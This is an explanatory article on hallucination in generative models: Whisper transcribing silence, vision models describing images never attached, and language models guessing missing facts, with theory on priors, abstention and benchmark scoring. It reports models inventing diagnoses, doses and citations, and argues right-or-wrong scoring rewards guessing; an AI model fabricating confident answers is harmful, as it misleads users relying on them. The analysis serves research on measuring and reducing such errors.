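# How generative models fill low-evidence inputs with content from their priors

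## What a low-evidence input is and what a model falls back on

Generative models learn the statistics of a large collection of examples and use them to produce text, images or other data. A low-evidence input carries little or no information about the correct output, as with silence, a blank image or a question with missing facts. Most generative models produce an output even for these inputs, and it is often fluent and specific but unsupported. Researchers commonly trace such output to the model's prior, which is what the model tends to output before the input has contributed any information. The model learns this tendency from its training data.

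Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a place where nobody is speaking. The model produced text for 26 of them. A typical output is "Thank you for watching".

Models can also invent the contents of a missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions such as what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray", without attaching an image. The models often answered anyway, describing car number plates and expiry dates and diagnosing melanomas and heart attacks.

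In a text example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so the question doesn't contain enough information to determine the dose. When questions had gaps like this, the reasoning models tested (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer.

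### How an input reaches the output

All three cases are conditional generation: a system produces an output, usually token by token, that should depend on a given input. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already written. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the pick is a special end marker. The probability of a whole output Y for an input X is therefore a product:

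P(Y | X) = P(first token | X) × P(second token | X, first token) × … × P(end marker | X, all earlier tokens)

Many systems have an encoder, which turns the input into internal vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the output from them. Whisper's encoder takes in 30 seconds of sound at a time. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, calls its decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Like any language model, the decoder predicts the next token from the text so far, but it also takes the sound as input. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the two parts connect in an earlier recogniser of the same general design. At every step an attention network assigns a weight to each encoder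 vector, and the decoder receives the weighted sum together with the previous token. If the weighted sum carries no useful information, the decoder still computes a probability for every possible next token from the previous tokens and continues to produce text.

Chat models that accept sound and pictures extend this arrangement. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a separate encoder handles each kind of input and a small connector network converts its vectors into the format in which the language model receives words. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a current model whose general audio encoder produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds of sound. These vectors join the text and image vectors in a single sequence, in order of time.

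A few recent models have no separate encoder. In Google's Gemma-4 12B, a single linear transformation maps each 40-millisecond window of raw sound, or each 48-by-48-pixel square, straight into the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that roughly the first 12 of the model's 48 layers still do an encoder's job, since the vectors for a given sound barely changed when the accompanying text or picture changed. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information those activations carry.

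Qwen3.8-Omni encodes ten seconds of silence as about 60 vectors, just as it does ten seconds of speech, and a black picture fills its places in the sequence like any other picture. A missing picture ordinarily adds no vectors, so the model receives only text that presupposes a picture. Blank and absent inputs are therefore different tests, and a model may pass one and fail the other.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

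Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is the standard way to explain what happens when there is little or no evidence. In speech recognition, the prior is the probability of a transcript before considering the audio. The likelihood is the probability of the audio if that transcript is correct. The posterior is the probability of the transcript given the audio. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all candidate transcripts.

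Older speech recognisers explicitly multiplied a prior by a likelihood. *Modeling Spoken Information Queries for Virtual Assistants* (2023) describes these hybrid systems, in which a language model supplied the prior and an acoustic model supplied the likelihood. Engineers trained the two models independently, and the recogniser chose the text with the largest product.

Take an imaginary recogniser with only three candidate transcripts, one of them empty.

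| Candidate transcript | Prior | Likelihood of clear audio | Posterior | Likelihood of uninformative audio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "turn left" | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.949 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (empty) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With clear audio of somebody saying "turn left", the three products are 0.012, 0.24 and 0.001. Dividing by their sum, 0.253, gives "turn left" a posterior of about 0.95, although "thank you" started out twice as probable. With audio that is equally likely under all three transcripts, the products are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.2, returns the prior. Any other shared likelihood would cancel in the same way. With this uninformative audio, a recogniser that always picks the most probable transcript writes "thank you" every time, and one that draws at random from the posterior writes words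 nine times in ten.

For real silence, however, equal likelihoods are a strange assumption, because saying "turn left" into a working microphone does not produce a silent recording. Suppose silence has a likelihood of 0.001 under either spoken phrase and 0.5 under the empty transcript. The empty transcript then has a posterior of 0.98, despite its low prior. Although silence doesn't indicate which words to write, it is strong evidence for writing none. The uninformative column therefore describes a recogniser that fails to use that evidence, and the Bayesian picture alone does not explain this failure.

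### Why "the prior takes over" is a hypothesis

Whisper and similar systems do not multiply separate acoustic and language model terms. Meng and colleagues explain that an end-to-end recogniser trains on pairs of recordings and transcripts and directly learns the probability of a transcript given a recording, with no clear division between an acoustic model and a language model. Its prior therefore cannot be read directly from the network.

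It is still possible to define one. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) writes it as the network's output averaged over all possible audio, each recording x weighted by how common it is:

p_prior(y) = Σₓ p(y | x) · p(x)

Nobody can compute this sum efficiently, so engineers approximate it by replacing the encoder's output with zeros, or with its average, and running the rest of the network alone. Meng and colleagues subtracted such an estimate from a recogniser's scores and added the scores of an outside language model. On speech from an unfamiliar domain, this cut word errors by up to 15.5% compared with adding the outside model without the subtraction. This is decent evidence that these networks learn something that works like a prior. However, the estimate can become unreliable on speech from outside the training domain, according to *Residual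 Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022).

An average over all audio differs from the response to one silent clip, which depends on what the model learned to associate with silence. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy (2025) relays reports from Whisper users that it transcribes complete silence as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic and as a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German. One user's explanation, which Healy endorses, is that Whisper's training data included YouTube videos with their subtitles. Subtitlers often put their credit at the end, where the soundtrack is music, applause or silence. If this explanation is right, the network learned to associate silence with credits just as it learned which sounds go with "turn left". In Bayesian terms, the likelihood would then favour the invented text, so the text would not come from the prior alone.

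Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, provide evidence on both accounts. They ran Whisper on more than 300,000 recordings without speech and compared the resulting phrases with a simple language model built from Wikipedia. "Thanks for watching" made up about 10% of the invented transcripts and "the" made up 2.5%, yet under the Wikipedia model "the" was at least several hundred times more probable. General English is clearly not the source. The source could be a prior formed on video subtitles or a learned link between silence and sign-offs, and the phrase counts can't distinguish the two.

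Their data rule out the strictest version of the prior account. They set Whisper to take the most probable token at every step, which removes chance. If the posterior had exactly equalled one fixed prior, every recording would have produced the same transcript. They collected 41,231 different transcripts, although two phrases made up about 35% of all transcripts. Cutting or extending a recording also usually changed its transcript. Nonverbal features of the sound evidently influence what Whisper writes.

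When a model is asked about an image, the question is itself evidence. A question about a chest X-ray makes lung findings more probable than number plates, so the model's fallback is the distribution of answers given the question. That distribution can also change with the rest of the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same benchmark questions without images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. Accuracy was lower with the note in most categories. They suggest that the model has two operating regimes, but acknowledge that they inferred this from outputs and did not identify the internal mechanism.

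Zolkepli writes that when acoustic evidence is weak "the prior takes over". This hypothesis predicts that the content a model invents will follow the statistics of its training data and will change little when irrelevant features of the input change. The speech results fit the first prediction reasonably well and the second only in part.

### Three failures that share a name

A hallucination is output content that the input, or the facts, do not support. The word covers failures with quite different causes.

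In the mildest case, a model gets a detail of a real input wrong. A speech recogniser that transcribes "the sky" as "this guy" has misinterpreted real speech, which Barański and colleagues call mishearing to distinguish it from hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error with text. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained all the evidence it needed.

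Inventing content for an absent or empty input is a separate error, and it is unusually easy to score. Standard measures of speech recognition compare the output with what somebody said, but *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the correct transcript of non-speech audio is empty, so any text is a hallucination. The visual version is called a mirage, an answer that describes or relies on an image the model was never given, with no sign of doubt. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations partly because a mirage can be correct, when the wording of the question or general knowledge is enough to find the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to blank and mismatched images, so mirage rates from the two papers count different events. A model that fills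 in the dog's missing weight is also inventing content for an absent input.

A model may also guess at a fact it never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The prompt was complete, but the model had retained no evidence of the date from its training.

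The distinction matters because the two failures are detected in different places, so a method that fixes one may not fix the other. A few lines of code can establish that a recording is silent or that a message has no image attached. Inspecting the birthday question will not show that the model cannot answer it, so any warning has to come from inside the model.

Some inputs contain evidence for one part of the output but none for another. Radford and colleagues noticed that early versions of Whisper added plausible but almost always wrong speaker names to transcripts. Many training transcripts named the speaker, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. Briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

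Unanswerable prompts also come in several kinds. They are questions with no correct answer, or none that anyone could find from what is given or known. Kirichenko and colleagues include questions that lack context, have an unclear intent or rest on a false premise, as well as questions whose answers are unsettled, depend on personal opinion or may have changed since the model was trained.

### Why "nothing" is an output

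The right response to a low-evidence input is usually abstention, which means declining to answer or outputting nothing because the evidence is insufficient. A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know" or, when asked what dose to give a dog, by answering that it depends on the dog's weight. A speech recogniser abstains by outputting an empty transcript.

A model has to learn to produce an empty transcript. The probabilities at each step add up to one, so the model always outputs some token. For the transcript to be empty, the end marker must be more probable than every word in the vocabulary at the first step, which happens only if training included enough examples with an empty answer. People who build speech corpora tend to cut recordings down to the stretches that contain speech. Zolkepli points out that models trained on such corpora get almost no examples with an empty answer.

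Some speech recognisers have a token they can output when there is nothing to transcribe. *Right Label Context in End-to-End Training of Time-Synchronous ASR Models* (2025) describes one family with a blank token, which lets the network pass over a moment of audio without writing anything, and another with an explicit token for silence. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to predict a no-speech marker, though on a reduced share of the segments without speech, so Zolkepli's statement that "silence is not a token it can emit" is slightly too strong. Training makes even less provision for missing images. According to Ahmed and colleagues, standard training data contain no absent or mismatched images, so the training objective never specifies a response to them.

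Teaching a model to output nothing brings the opposite risk, that it will abstain when the input contains enough evidence to answer. Suppose a speech recogniser that never writes a word is tested on 50 silent clips and 50 clips of speech. Its hallucination rate, the share of inputs on which it produces unsupported content, is 0%. Its false abstention rate, the share of inputs with enough evidence on which it abstains, is 100%, because it abstains on every speech clip. Its coverage, the share of all inputs that it answers, is zero. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that a language model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but fails at the basic task of modelling language.

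Real systems move towards this extreme. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. Zolkepli concluded that it had learned "a prior against emitting text" rather than a way to detect silence. Ahmed and colleagues trained image models to decline to answer when the picture was blank or wrong. Mirages became much rarer, but false abstention on valid images ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of a single model. Without a false abstention rate, a hallucination rate cannot show whether a model distinguishes good evidence from bad or just answers less often.

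A reported rate also needs to come with its counting rule. On Zolkepli's silent clips, large-v3 scores 61.9% if only outputs containing words are counted, but 100% if any output counts, even a lone full stop.

Kirichenko and colleagues report recall, the share of unanswerable prompts on which a model abstains, and check it with precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Precision depends on the mix of prompts, so it can be high even when a model abstains too often. On a test with 900 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, a model that abstains on everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, but its false abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, is 100%.

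One compromise is to let a system answer only when its confidence is high, so that it makes fewer errors but answers fewer inputs. This depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is well calibrated on one set of inputs may not be on another. The imaginary recogniser that gives "thank you" a probability of 0.6 is well calibrated on muffled recordings if 60% of them contain the phrase. It is badly calibrated on silent recordings, where it gives the same 0.6 but is always wrong.

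## What theory says about empty inputs and guessing

Two bodies of theory offer explanations for why generative models answer questions without the information they need. The first covers missing inputs, such as a picture that a user asks about but didn't attach, and the second covers missing knowledge, such as a birthday that the model never learned. Both attribute invented answers to how developers train and score models, and both rely on idealised assumptions.

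### How little a model loses by ignoring the picture

Ahmed and colleagues start from the quantity that developers minimise when they train a model to answer questions about images. Each training example has an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. The model gives the correct answer some probability, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all examples:

L = average of −log p(A | Q, V)

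With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/4 gives 2 bits.

The best possible model outputs the true probability of each answer given both the question and the image. Its loss is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has both. Now take a model that ignores the image. The best it can do is output the true probability of each answer given the question alone, for a loss of H(A | Q). The first proposition of Ahmed and colleagues is that the second model is worse than the first by exactly

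H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between answer and image given the question. It measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. The proof uses only Gibbs' inequality, the standard result that predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest average loss.

The more predictable an answer is from the question alone, the less a model can lower its training loss by using the image. Suppose every training question is "Is the wrist in this X-ray broken?" and there are only two images, a broken wrist that appears in 90% of the examples and a healthy one that appears in the rest. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The loss from ignoring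 the image would be 1 bit if the two images were equally common, and about 0.08 bits if 99% of the examples showed the broken wrist.

Real questions are often predictable in this way. Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial models questions from ten domains without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, though this criterion is generous because it allows five chances at a lucky guess. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. Ahmed and colleagues note that these figures do not estimate the mutual information itself.

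I(A; V | Q) is rarely zero, and whenever it is above zero, the model with the lowest loss uses the image. So training favors using the image, though sometimes only weakly. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that weak training pressure might fail because the language part of the model has already learned from so much text that answering from the question alone works well from the start, which leaves little error for the vision part to learn from. This is plausible, but the proposition does not prove it.

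The argument also has a larger gap, because it does not explain mirages on absent images. A model can read every real image perfectly and still invent one when none is provided. The wrist model with zero loss might do this, because its training never included a question without an X-ray.

### Filling in the absent picture

Standard training data contain no examples with a missing image, so the model's output in that case has no effect on the loss. The model could answer a question about an absent X-ray with "yes", "no" or "you haven't attached an X-ray" and still get a perfect training score. Its actual answer depends on how the network happens to generalise.

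The second proposition of Ahmed and colleagues offers a guess about how it generalises. Suppose the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that its training data make likely for that question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q)

The term p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, according to the training data. In the wrist example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 1 for the broken wrist and 0 for the healthy one, so without an image, "yes" gets 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. "You haven't attached an X-ray" gets 0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0, because the model never gives that answer for a real image and so no average over real images can produce it.

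Ahmed and colleagues then simplify further by replacing the average with the answer for the single most likely image. In the wrist example, this gives "yes" a probability of 1 instead of 0.9, which is close enough. The approximation would be poor if 55% of the wrists were broken, because the average would be 0.55 and the shortcut would still give 1.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that the response to an absent image is unsupervised, which follows directly from the definition of the loss. The averaging is an assumption, which they introduce with the word "suppose". It is hard to test from answers alone because a simpler account makes the same prediction. Averaging the true answer probabilities over images, each weighted by its true probability given the question, yields p(a | q), which is also what the best image-ignoring model outputs. One model might form an internal stand-in for the missing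 X-ray, while another might only have learned that questions about broken wrists usually have the answer "yes". Both would answer "yes" with a probability of 0.9. Ahmed and colleagues mention that other researchers have proposed both mechanisms, and they argue that standard training penalises neither.

The formula implies that guesses will tend towards noteworthy findings. People tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, so p̂(v | q) concentrates on those. Even if most X-rayed wrists in a clinic are healthy, the wrist model would still tend to answer "broken" when the X-ray was missing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this tendency fits the alarming diagnoses in the mirages that Asadi and colleagues collected.

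The same argument applies to any kind of input missing from the training data, including blank or mismatched pictures and, for recognisers trained only on speech, silence. The obvious remedy is to add such inputs to the training data, with declining as the correct response. Ahmed and colleagues do this in one of the two stages of TIDE, their proposed training method.

### From writing true statements to recognising them

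Missing knowledge needs a different theory, because a model can lack knowledge even when its input is complete. Kalai and colleagues proposed one in a September 2025 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They consider pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and show that a well-trained model will produce errors even if the corpus contains none.

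Their central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E (in this part of the theory V no longer stands for an image). Then set a classification test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the corpus, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: it classes a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem relates the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err, to the share of test items that it misclassifies, err_iiv:

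err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures a weak form of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output above the 1/|E| cut-off and the share of real text above it.

The proof looks at the two kinds of classification mistake separately.

- Some errors lie above the cut-off, so the model wrongly classes them as valid. Each one makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test but at least 1/|E| of the model's output, so the model writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
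- Some valid texts lie below the cut-off, so the model wrongly classes them as errors. If real text falls below the cut-off a certain share of the time, a calibrated model's output does too. The valid texts down there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

For example, suppose the corpus never mentions a person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model classes them all as errors. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

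The bound does not rule out a model that always answers "I don't know", because such a model can have a large δ. If the corpus always states a date and the model never does, all of the model's output is above the cut-off and none of the real text is. Then δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. Avoiding errors therefore means departing from the distribution of the training text, which pretraining discourages. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have a small δ.

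### Facts that appear once

To turn this into a rate, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data could reveal. Birthdays are the standard example. A model can memorise the birthdays in its corpus but can only guess at the rest, so its error rate depends on how often people ask about them.

There is an old way to estimate that, due to Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953. The probability that the next item drawn will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of further statements drawn from the same source would concern people whose birthday the corpus doesn't contain at all. Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that state such one-off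 facts the singleton rate, sr. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises this result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That summary leaves out the bound's correction terms, which lower the guaranteed minimum substantially when there are fewer training examples. For a calibrated model, the minimum in the birthday case is about 18% with 100 million examples but under 8% with one million. With ten thousand, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

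The theorem holds even if the model memorises everything it has seen, including the one-off facts, as the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows. The errors come from facts the model has not seen, and the one-off facts only indicate how many of those there are. Training provides no information about an unseen birthday, so the proof can treat the birthday as if it were chosen after training. Whatever the model has learned, its classifier then does no better than a coin toss on that person's dates. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the minimum, so the bound is nearly the best possible. On unseen questions, this model abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus therefore doesn't remove the errors,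 because a calibrated model learns how often to abstain but not on which questions.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They showed that calibrated models must hallucinate on arbitrary facts, and stressed that the reason is unrelated to network architecture or data quality. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) lists the terms in their bound: the share of facts that appear once, the model's calibration error, the size of the corpus and a sparsity parameter. Their version did not include prompts or an option to abstain, so it could not describe a model that chooses between guessing and declining. The 2025 theorem includes both prompts and abstention.

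The singleton bound doesn't account for some well-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers mention publications repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so the singleton rate for citations should be low, yet language models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK to a limitation of the model, which receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and counts correctly. Both kinds of error are consistent with the general theorem, since a poor model also misclassifies, but the theorem gives no independent way to predict their rate.

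The theory also applies better to missing knowledge than to missing inputs, because it defines errors using only the prompt and the response. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Whether that answer is wrong depends on what the person meant, which isn't in the prompt, and they leave such cases to future work.

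### Right-or-wrong scoring

After pretraining, developers train models to be helpful and accurate, which could in principle teach them to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that standard evaluations discourage it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than abstaining.

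Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a decent answer containing made-up facts.

They also show how this scoring ranks two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

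Penalties for errors change the best strategy, and it's simple to work out how. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. Answering with a probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

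L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Probability of being correct | Average score for answering, no penalty | Average score for answering, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.00 | abstain |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | either |
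| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | answer |

Kalai and colleagues trace the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, on pattern recognisers with a reject option, which lets them decline to classify an input. Such a recogniser should reject an input when the probability of the input's most likely class is below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

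Kalai and colleagues also propose that evaluations state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They want the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards to adopt such penalties, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. They tested four leading models with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61). With the scoring stated in the question, it raised all four scores at every penalty they tried. When the penalty was zero, they changed the safeguard to choose the better of the two answers, because abstaining would have had no benefit.

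The threshold rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. Without an X-ray, the wrist model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, which is above 0.75, so a system that applied the rule would answer. But 0.9 is the share of broken wrists in the training data, and the model has not seen this patient's wrist. The rule requires the probability that the answer is correct for this patient, which a model that fills in a missing picture may not compute. So even a model with ideal scoring incentives could produce mirages if it does not detect that the picture is missing.

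### Objections to the incentive account

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the most direct published objection. They argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of text. It has no representation of what it knows, so it has no uncertainty to act on, and where its training data are sparse it must produce something plausible. They say that rewarding abstention would teach it when people typically write "I don't know", but not when it actually doesn't know. They propose instead an external checker, called a Licensing Oracle, that compares each claim with a structured database and forces an abstention when the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

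Kalai and colleagues reply to the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by arguing that language models can abstain when uncertain. Their preprint gives the example of a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is easy to build, but it is closer to the oracle Ackermann and Emanuilov describe than to a transformer, so the example does little to answer their argument.

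The SimpleQA figures are a better reply. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were correct. When instructed to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything, and only 22% of its answers were correct. The two percentages would have been about the same if its abstentions had been unrelated to whether it could answer correctly. Something in the model evidently distinguishes, imperfectly, between questions it can answer and questions it can't. I think whether to call that "uncertainty" is secondary.

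Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument about guarantees is stronger. Learned abstention can fail on unfamiliar questions, while an external check works wherever its database covers the claim. But they are probably wrong to blame the transformer architecture, since the lower bound applies to any calibrated model of the training text.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a milder criticism, that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but do not separate them by experiment. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

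The scoring argument proves that guessing maximises a benchmark score, but this makes models guess more only if developers train or select them for that score. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this, which is likely, but don't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from it.

*Innovation* (2026) shows that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the corpus is large enough, unless one assumes something about how probabilities are spread over facts. The paper uses a different argument to prove that, even with a large corpus, a model that gives probability to statements beyond those in its training data must hallucinate at a rate comparable to that probability. This result depends on how much probability the model gives to such statements, not on how many facts appear once in the data.

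### Rates and content in real models

None of these results predicts how often a particular model will invent something. Ahmed and colleagues state that their first proposition concerns the best achievable loss, not a measured mirage rate. The singleton bound gives a numerical minimum, but only for a pretrained model, arbitrary facts and a known singleton rate. Later training can change a model's calibration, and the preprint reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards, so the minimum does not carry over to the chat models people use.

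Theory is even less specific about what a model will make up. In the arbitrary-facts setting, every wrong birthday is assumed to be equally likely, so the theorem cannot explain why a model might favour 1 January. Researchers could use the imputation formula to predict which fracture or tumour a model will describe, but only if they knew which images were paired with each question in its training data, which developers of leading models rarely publish.

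## Speech recognisers given silence, noise and music

Recordings without speech give the cleanest measurements of how often a real model invents content, because any text in their transcripts is an error. Most published figures are for Whisper. For a single version, large-v3, they range from 21% to 100%, partly because the software around the model can discard a transcript.

### How Whisper leaves a passage blank

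Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter to that length. In each window, the decoder first predicts a token for one of 99 languages. Radford and colleagues trained it to predict a no-speech marker in that position instead when a window contained no speech. The next tokens set the task (transcription or translation) and whether to write timestamps. The decoder then predicts the words, one token at a time, until it reaches the end marker.

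The decoder writes a transcript even when the no-speech marker has a high probability, and the software then keeps or discards it. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability was not enough on its own to identify windows without speech, so by default the software discards a window's text only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1. That average is −1 if every token has a probability of about 0.37.

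The log-probability condition keeps real speech that the marker would have dropped, but it also keeps invented text with a high probability. Suppose Whisper gives a window of applause a no-speech probability of 0.9 and then writes "Thank you for watching", with a probability of 0.6 for each token. The average log-probability is −0.51, so the software keeps the sentence. Stock phrases are especially likely to be kept, because each word of a familiar phrase makes the next one probable.

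Other rules deal with bad transcripts more generally. The software decodes a window again, with some randomness, if the text's average log-probability is below −1 or if the text is so repetitive that it compresses by a factor of more than 2.4. It can also give the decoder the text of one window as context for the next. Radford and colleagues call these rules a workaround and still list "complete hallucination", a transcript unrelated to the audio, among Whisper's remaining errors.

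### What 300,000 recordings without speech produced

In the largest test, Barański and colleagues ran large-v3 on 301,317 files. About 84% came from AudioSet, a collection of 10-second YouTube clips. The rest came from three smaller sound collections, plus 9,301 files of silence, white noise and pink noise they generated. They removed everything tagged as speech, voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the tags did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They set the language to English, turned off random sampling and left the other settings at their defaults. They ignored outputs that contained only punctuation or symbols.

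Whisper wrote text for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these transcripts, and the ten most common outputs made up just over half. Less common outputs included "i'm not sure what i'm doing here", "meow" and a credit for the subtitling community Amara. About a third of the invented transcripts appeared only once.

Across six categories of AudioSet clips, the share that produced text varied modestly, from 31% for environmental and background sounds to 49% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Animal sounds most often made the decoder repeat the same text in a loop, and the output was often an imitation such as "woof".

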